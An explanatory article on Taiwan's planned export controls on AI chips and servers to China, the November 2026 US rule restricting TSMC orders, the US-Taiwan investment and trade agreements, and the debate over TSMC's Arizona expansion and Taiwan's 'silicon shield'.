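In October, Kung told Bloomberg that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its controlled goods, and that shipping them to China in breach of the controls would be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. He gave no starting date, according to 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). The penalty would be up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The Act already sets these maximum penalties, so the plan would extend an existing crime to more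 goods.

In November 2025 the ministry proposed adding 18 items to its control lists, including advanced semiconductor equipment and quantum computers (Taipei Times, 2025). Exporters would then need a permit for these items, but selling them to China without one would not be a crime unless the ministry also added them to the twelve kinds of goods for which China is a restricted region. Article 13 of the Act lets the ministry announce both the goods and the regions itself, so it could apparently do this without a vote in the legislature.

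On 2 November 2026, a legislative committee held a hearing on a bill from members of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party to tighten controls on chip exports to China, according to 台灣大紀元's *晶片輸陸 經濟部研議加強管制* (2026). 公視新聞's *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (2026) reported that the China restriction still covered only the twelve kinds of equipment at that point, not integrated circuits or key wafer materials.

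Two days later, the ministry intended to go further and align Taiwan's rules with the FDPR, as it had agreed to do in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with Washington, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). Full alignment would require a Taiwanese permit for any chip that needs an American licence under the FDPR. Taiwanese prosecutors could then prosecute the unlicensed sale itself. A narrower version might cover only AI chips above a set threshold. In June, one of Bloomberg's sources said Taipei had not decided how much of American policy to adopt.

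蕃新聞 reported on 7 December that the ministry was still drafting the tighter controls, so the existing rules still apply. Exporters need a permit for SHTC and for anything going to a listed buyer. For exports to China, criminal liability applies only to the twelve kinds of equipment.

The planned crime would also be harder to prove when goods travel by indirect routes. If a dealer declares Japan as the destination and the server later turns up in China, prosecutors would have to show that the dealer was really shipping to China. The ministry's 2022 list of restricted regions names the mainland but not Hong Kong, which could complicate a case like the one in May. The legislature's legal bureau argued in July that controls should apply at an earlier point, to stop exporters from using indirect routes.

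### The American rule of November 2026

While Taipei was still drafting, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed what TSMC could make for Chinese customers. TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American export licence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which cited two people familiar with the matter. These customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, but not with the high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging that most high-performance AI processors need.

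Until then, TSMC could decide whether American controls applied to a Chinese company's design by examining its computing power and other features. Under the new rule, TSMC must presume that an advanced chip for an affected customer needs a licence unless an exception applies. The US government's list of approved chip designers includes Nvidia, AMD and Taiwan's MediaTek but no company from mainland China.

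The old arrangement seems to have left a gap. One source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, although Reuters could not verify how they obtained the chips. In June, two US senators had warned that Chinese companies could order custom chips through overseas subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). TSMC now checks customers' parent companies, main shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through companies in Taiwan.

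TSMC stopped the orders to comply with the American rule. Taiwan had not made unlicensed chip sales to unlisted Chinese designers a crime, so TSMC's change shows little about Taiwan's own controls. 蕃新聞 reports that the American rule also covers chip designers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, though it describes the rule as a draft when it was already in force. The rule has affected other Taiwanese companies too. The server maker Gigabyte, which does 20 to 25 percent of its server business in Southeast Asia, has put some orders for the region on hold while it waits for export licences.

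A Taiwanese version of these controls would let prosecutors in Taipei bring their own cases, but would also expose companies to more pressure from Beijing. Researchers at the Chung-Hua Institution warned that Taiwanese companies already face conflicting security laws. China introduced new rules against foreign sanctions in April 2026, and the researchers said Taiwanese engineers based in cities such as Shanghai could face enforcement or be barred from leaving China.

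### The curbs on South Africa

Taipei has been reluctant to use chips as leverage even outside its conflict with China. In 2025 it restricted AI chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's de facto embassy there. It reversed the decision two days later, according to Bloomberg. Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said soon afterwards that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors, but would need to respond if others harmed its interests.

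Taipei used the South African curbs to pressure a government in a diplomatic dispute, whereas it justified the Huawei listing by the risk of military use. Lin left open the possibility of using chips as diplomatic leverage again, but Taiwan withdrew the curbs within two days, which gives other governments less reason to take such a threat seriously.

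## How Taipei answers US demands while trying to keep the silicon shield

Since early 2025 the Trump administration has asked Taiwan to help move chip production to America, to invest there or face tariffs, and to tighten its export controls on China. Taipei has promised the investment and agreed to align its controls with Washington's. It has refused to split chip production equally with the United States and insists that TSMC's most advanced technology will stay in Taiwan.

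| US demand | What Taipei granted | What it refused | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips made in America | Support for TSMC's Arizona plan, with $44 billion approved so far | An even split of production | How much leading-edge capacity may move in the end |
| Investment, under threat of tariffs | $250 billion from companies and $250 billion in state credit guarantees | Nothing in public | Approval of the trade agreement by the legislature |
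| Tighter controls on China | A promise to align with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) | Nothing in public | Which chips the new rules will cover, and when |

### The call for an even split

In September 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told NewsNation that he had suggested a 50-50 split to Taiwan, with each side producing half of the chips American customers need. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's negotiators, rejected the idea on 1 October. She said her team had never made such a commitment and would not agree to one.

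Trump set a similar goal in July 2026, when he said the Arizona expansion would help raise America's share of the chip market to 50 percent by the end of his term. Economic Affairs Minister Kung Ming-hsin answered that TSMC was building or planning 16 fabs and advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, more than the United States could ever build, according to 中央社's *經長：台積電在台灣將建16座廠 美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026).

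On TSMC's current schedule, only two Arizona fabs, making N4 and N3 chips, will be in production when Trump leaves office in January 2029, so TSMC cannot bring the American share of leading-edge production close to half by then. The two governments' published terms set amounts of investment but not shares of production.

### The investment deal and the trade agreement

Taiwan and the United States signed two deals in early 2026, including one on investment on 15 January. Taiwanese chip and technology companies are to invest at least $250 billion in America, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade Investment* (2026). Taiwan's government is to guarantee another $250 billion in credit for further projects, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *What’s In the New US-Taiwan “Agreement on Reciprocal Trade”?* (2026). A guarantee costs the government money only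 if a borrower fails to repay, so the often-quoted total of $500 billion combines planned spending with insurance for lenders.

In return, Washington agreed to cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent and to limit any future tariff on chips. Chip tariffs come under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. According to the Commerce Department's January fact sheet, a Taiwanese company building a plant in America may import up to two and a half times the plant's planned capacity free of the Section 232 tariff. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to one and a half times its capacity.

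A company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. It would have to start another project to keep its allowance from shrinking.

The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) followed on 12 February. It kept the 15 percent rate and promised Taiwanese chips the most favourable treatment under Section 232, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan signs trade deal with U.S. to cut tariffs, open markets* (2026). Taiwan agreed to lower or remove 99 percent of its tariff barriers to American goods and to buy about $85 billion of American energy, power equipment and aircraft by 2030. If Taiwan signs a new preferential trade deal with China, the United States may end the agreement and restore its tariffs.

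According to the Global Taiwan Institute, Taiwan must also maintain a full review of inbound and outbound investment. Washington has thus asked Taipei to keep the same kind of review that the ministry would use to enforce the N-1 rule. American officials could still object if the ministry used it to refuse a fab in Arizona.

### The legal status of the deals

The ART needs the approval of Taiwan's legislature, where the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and Taiwan People's Party together hold a majority. In late November 2026, Taiwan's Cabinet and ruling party still relied on it as an agreement signed by both sides (應, 2026, *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅 政院：對台美談判結果有信心*). Unless the legislature has approved it, the ART is a political commitment, not yet law. The ministry can still carry out much of the export-control part by changing its own lists.

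The US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, removing the legal basis for the 15 percent rate. Trump then imposed tariffs under another trade law, but a US trade court ruled against them in May. On 24 July his administration imposed new ones under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows penalties for unfair trade practices. Taiwan's rate was 10 percent, with nothing added where the ordinary duty was already at least 10 percent, according to フォーカス台湾's *米国が新関税発動 台湾には10％適用 MFN税率には上乗せなし＝行政院副院長* (2026).

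In late November Washington proposed another round of Section 301 tariffs, on 14 trading partners. Taipei said it was confident its rate would be the agreed 15 percent, according to RYT9's *ไต้หวันมั่นใจสหรัฐฯ คงภาษี 15% ตามดีลเดิม* (2026). Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said the results of the American investigation were a recommendation, not the final rate.

The court rulings left the threat of chip tariffs in place because those tariffs would fall under Section 232, a separate law. In December Trump repeated that foreign companies could face tariffs of up to 300 percent if they sold in America without building there.

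### TSMC's American pledges

TSMC announced a $12 billion project in Arizona in May 2020 and had expanded it to more than $65 billion by April 2024, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). The company added $100 billion at the White House in March 2025 for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. It added another $100 billion on 16 July 2026, bringing the plan to $265 billion and 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The department presented the July pledge as a result of the January deal.

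TSMC expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new plants and equipment worldwide in 2026. At that rate, the Arizona plan equals more than four years of its total capital spending.

Trump has quoted a higher total for TSMC's US investment than the company has. On 4 December 2026, at the groundbreaking for the fifth Arizona fab, TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei joked that every meeting with the president cost him another $100 billion. Trump then announced a total of $365 billion and corrected Lutnick for using the lower figure. TSMC later told Reuters that the $100 billion was its July pledge and the total was still $265 billion, but a White House official repeated the higher number, according to 凤凰网科技's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026).

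In October, Trump said a Taiwanese chip company was investing $500 billion. The Ministry of Economic Affairs replied that TSMC had announced $265 billion (張, 2026, *川普稱「台灣晶片廠」赴美投資5千億美元！經濟部：尊重布局、關鍵技術根留台灣*). Trump may have taken his figure from the January deal, which covers all Taiwanese technology companies and includes the credit guarantees.

In September 2026 Taiwanese media reported that TSMC planned a second American campus, with six more advanced fabs outside Arizona, probably in Dallas, Texas. The plan is still unconfirmed. Wu Cheng-wen, who heads Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, said Texas was a possible choice because it already has a chip industry, but that TSMC's board would have to decide, according to 三立新聞網's *傳台積電擬赴德州設第2園區 吳誠文：根留台灣不會改變* (2026). The "South Campus" that Trump announced in December is a separate project in Phoenix.

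### What Taipei says will stay

In July, the Cabinet promised to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan. It also said that it respected companies' expansion in the United States to meet global demand and that it supported more TSMC fabs at home (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home*).

In September Wu promised that TSMC's research and development would stay rooted in Taiwan and that "this policy will never change". In October the ministry said the same of "key forward-looking technologies".

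These officials' statements create no legal duty for TSMC. They also have different aims. TSMC could keep its research in Hsinchu and still move half its production, or keep most production in Taiwan while its American fabs caught up with the newest node. The officials set no minimum for Taiwan's share of capacity, so nobody can say at what point an expansion in Arizona would break the promise.

### The gap in nodes

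TSMC's production in Arizona is two full generations behind its production in Taiwan today. On TSMC's schedule, the gap will be about one generation when Arizona starts N3 in 2027, and again when it starts N2 around the end of the decade.

The gap between Taiwan and Arizona is closing slowly. N3 will reach Arizona nearly five years after Taiwan, and N2 about four years after, partly because fabs take longer to build in Arizona. TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than four years from announcement to volume production, while its Kaohsiung fab took two, according to 三立新聞網's *加碼對美投資！台積電擴建2奈米 產業人士曝「護國神山」5年計畫* (2026). If the government dropped the N-1 rule, the gap would probably still last for some years.

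In December TSMC included A14 among the processes it will run in Arizona, according to 蕃新聞's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026). Trump said the fifth fab would make the world's first 1.4-nanometre chips, 张 reported. That contradicts TSMC's schedule, which has A14 in volume production in Taiwan in 2028, barely a year after work on the Arizona fab began in earnest. Under the N-1 rule, TSMC could bring A14 to Arizona only after the generation that follows it is running in Taiwan.

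### The share of capacity

For now TSMC makes all its N3 and N2 chips in Taiwan, but forecasts consistently show Taiwan's share falling. The ministry expects America's share to be 15 percent in 2030 and 20 percent in 2036. Wei has given a higher figure. He said on TSMC's April 2025 earnings call that about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond would be in Arizona once the company finished building there.

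The two forecasts cover different nodes and dates, so both could be right. Neither includes the four fabs and packaging plants that TSMC added in July 2026, which will raise the American share unless the company expands just as fast in Taiwan.

Kung's comparison of plant numbers is less useful. When he counted 16 projects in Taiwan, TSMC planned eight fabs and packaging plants in Arizona. Two weeks later it planned 12 there, and six more in Texas would bring the US total to 18. His count leaves out the many fabs TSMC already runs in Taiwan, and fabs differ in size, so the United States could pass 16 plants and still have far less capacity. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026) reported his claim as one about capacity, which is easier to defend.

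Taiwan's share of TSMC's advanced capacity can fall even if its overseas fabs stay a generation behind. Suppose, hypothetically, that TSMC can make 100,000 wafers a month at N2 and finer, all in Taiwan, and then adds 40,000 a month of A14 in Taiwan and 35,000 a month of N2 in Arizona. Arizona is still a generation behind, so the investment passes the N-1 rule. Taiwan's own capacity at N2 and finer has grown by 40 percent, but its share of the total has dropped from 100 to 80 percent.

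If TSMC built more fabs in Arizona with every new generation, it could comply with the N-1 rule and still end up making most of its chips in America. The rule limits which nodes TSMC can use abroad but not how many wafers it can make there. Only the ministry's approval of each investment could limit that number, and the ministry has not published a ceiling.

### The location of research

TSMC opened its global research centre in Taiwan and is developing its 1.4-nanometre process there. The Arizona plan also includes a research centre. Wu's promise does not obviously rule this out, because a company can develop new processes at home while engineers abroad improve the yield of those already in production.

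Where TSMC first brings a new node into volume production is a better indicator of where its research is based than the number of research buildings, because its research teams have to be close by at that stage. N2 started in Taiwan, and TSMC plans to start A14 there too, so by this measure Taiwan has lost nothing so far. However, research matters less to the shield in a short crisis, because a blockade that stopped shipments would leave customers short of current wafers long before a delay to the next process affected them.

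### Why TSMC builds abroad

TSMC says its American expansion follows customer demand. At the December ceremony, Wei called it a commitment to give customers the capacity they need, and AMD chief executive Lisa Su said her company hoped to be among the first to use A14 and advanced packaging in Arizona. TSMC has also named Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Qualcomm as customers that will get more American-made chips.

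Trump credits his tariffs for TSMC's US investment. The timing partly supports this, since $200 billion of the $265 billion dates from his second term. TSMC also expects overseas production to cut its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next few years, which suggests that customers' preference for US production isn't its only reason to build there.

But demand for AI chips rose sharply in the same period, and TSMC had committed $65 billion before Trump returned to office. It has been awarded up to $6.6 billion in US public money toward that investment under the CHIPS Act, according to 黃 (2026), in *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億*. The two explanations also overlap, because a customer that fears a tariff on imported chips will ask TSMC for chips made in the US.

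### The fear of hollowing out

Taiwanese critics fear that the island will gradually lose its chip industry. After the March 2025 pledge, former president Ma Ying-jeou of the KMT accused the government of selling TSMC to Trump as a protection fee. The government answers that TSMC is still expanding in Taiwan, and the projects Kung counted support this. The industry is not yet hollowing out, since it is building more than a dozen plants in Taiwan.

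The critics' argument is stronger for TSMC's suppliers than for TSMC itself. The January deal covers the suppliers and supporting industries around the fabs, and Taipei has offered to guarantee loans for their move. Taiwan's advantage depends on chemical makers, equipment engineers and packaging companies being a short drive from each other. If many of these suppliers use state-backed loans to build a second base in Arizona, TSMC will find it easier to start a new node there. That change would be visible in figures for suppliers' investment in Taiwan earlier than in TSMC's own plans.

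In the legislature, the opposition has focused on trade. The KMT says the ART could harm Taiwan's carmakers and farmers, and the Taiwan People's Party has asked whether tariffs on chips and related products will rise despite the concessions. Taipei cannot rule out an increase while the American investigations continue.

### The American view of the risk

American officials see the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan as a danger in itself. The White House said in December that national security experts had warned for decades about the lack of a domestic chip supply, according to 蕃新聞's *川普宣布台積電擴大投資美國3650億美元* (2026). In 2025, Lutnick directly challenged the silicon shield, asking how America would get the chips it needed to defend Taiwan if Taiwan made nearly all of them.

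Taiwanese supporters of the silicon shield reply that the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan if it had its own chip supply. Both arguments can be right, since fabs in Arizona would make it easier for the United States either to fight a long war or to stay out.

Whether Taipei can meet US demands and keep the silicon shield depends on how much capacity moves. The US armed forces need only a small part of the world's advanced chips, so an American share of 15 or 20 percent would probably cover them, but it would not replace what Nvidia, Apple and the data centres buy from Taiwan. At the levels the ministry forecasts, the expansion therefore addresses much of Lutnick's military concern and leaves most of America's economic dependence in place. A 50 percent share would remove much of that dependence, which helps explain why Taipei refused the even split but accepted the investment.

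### Whether chips deter Beijing

Some analysts doubt that the shield deters China at all. Matthew Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, argued in 2022 that Beijing does not behave in ways that look rational to people in democracies. A leadership that sees unification as a historic duty might accept an economic disaster to achieve it. Russia's leaders accepted heavy economic losses when they invaded Ukraine that year.

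Defenders can answer that the shield only has to add to China's other reasons not to attack. A US government analysis found that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could cost the world economy as much as $2.5 trillion, and Bloomberg put the cost of a conflict at $5 trillion. Still, the absence of a war is weak evidence that the shield works, because American military power and the difficulty of crossing the strait would also explain it.

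Export controls also weaken the silicon shield's deterrent effect on China. A Chinese company that already cannot buy TSMC's advanced chips has less to lose if the fabs stop, while its American competitors would lose a great deal. *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Taipei's leaders have been uneasy about restricting chip sales because the industry has made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world.
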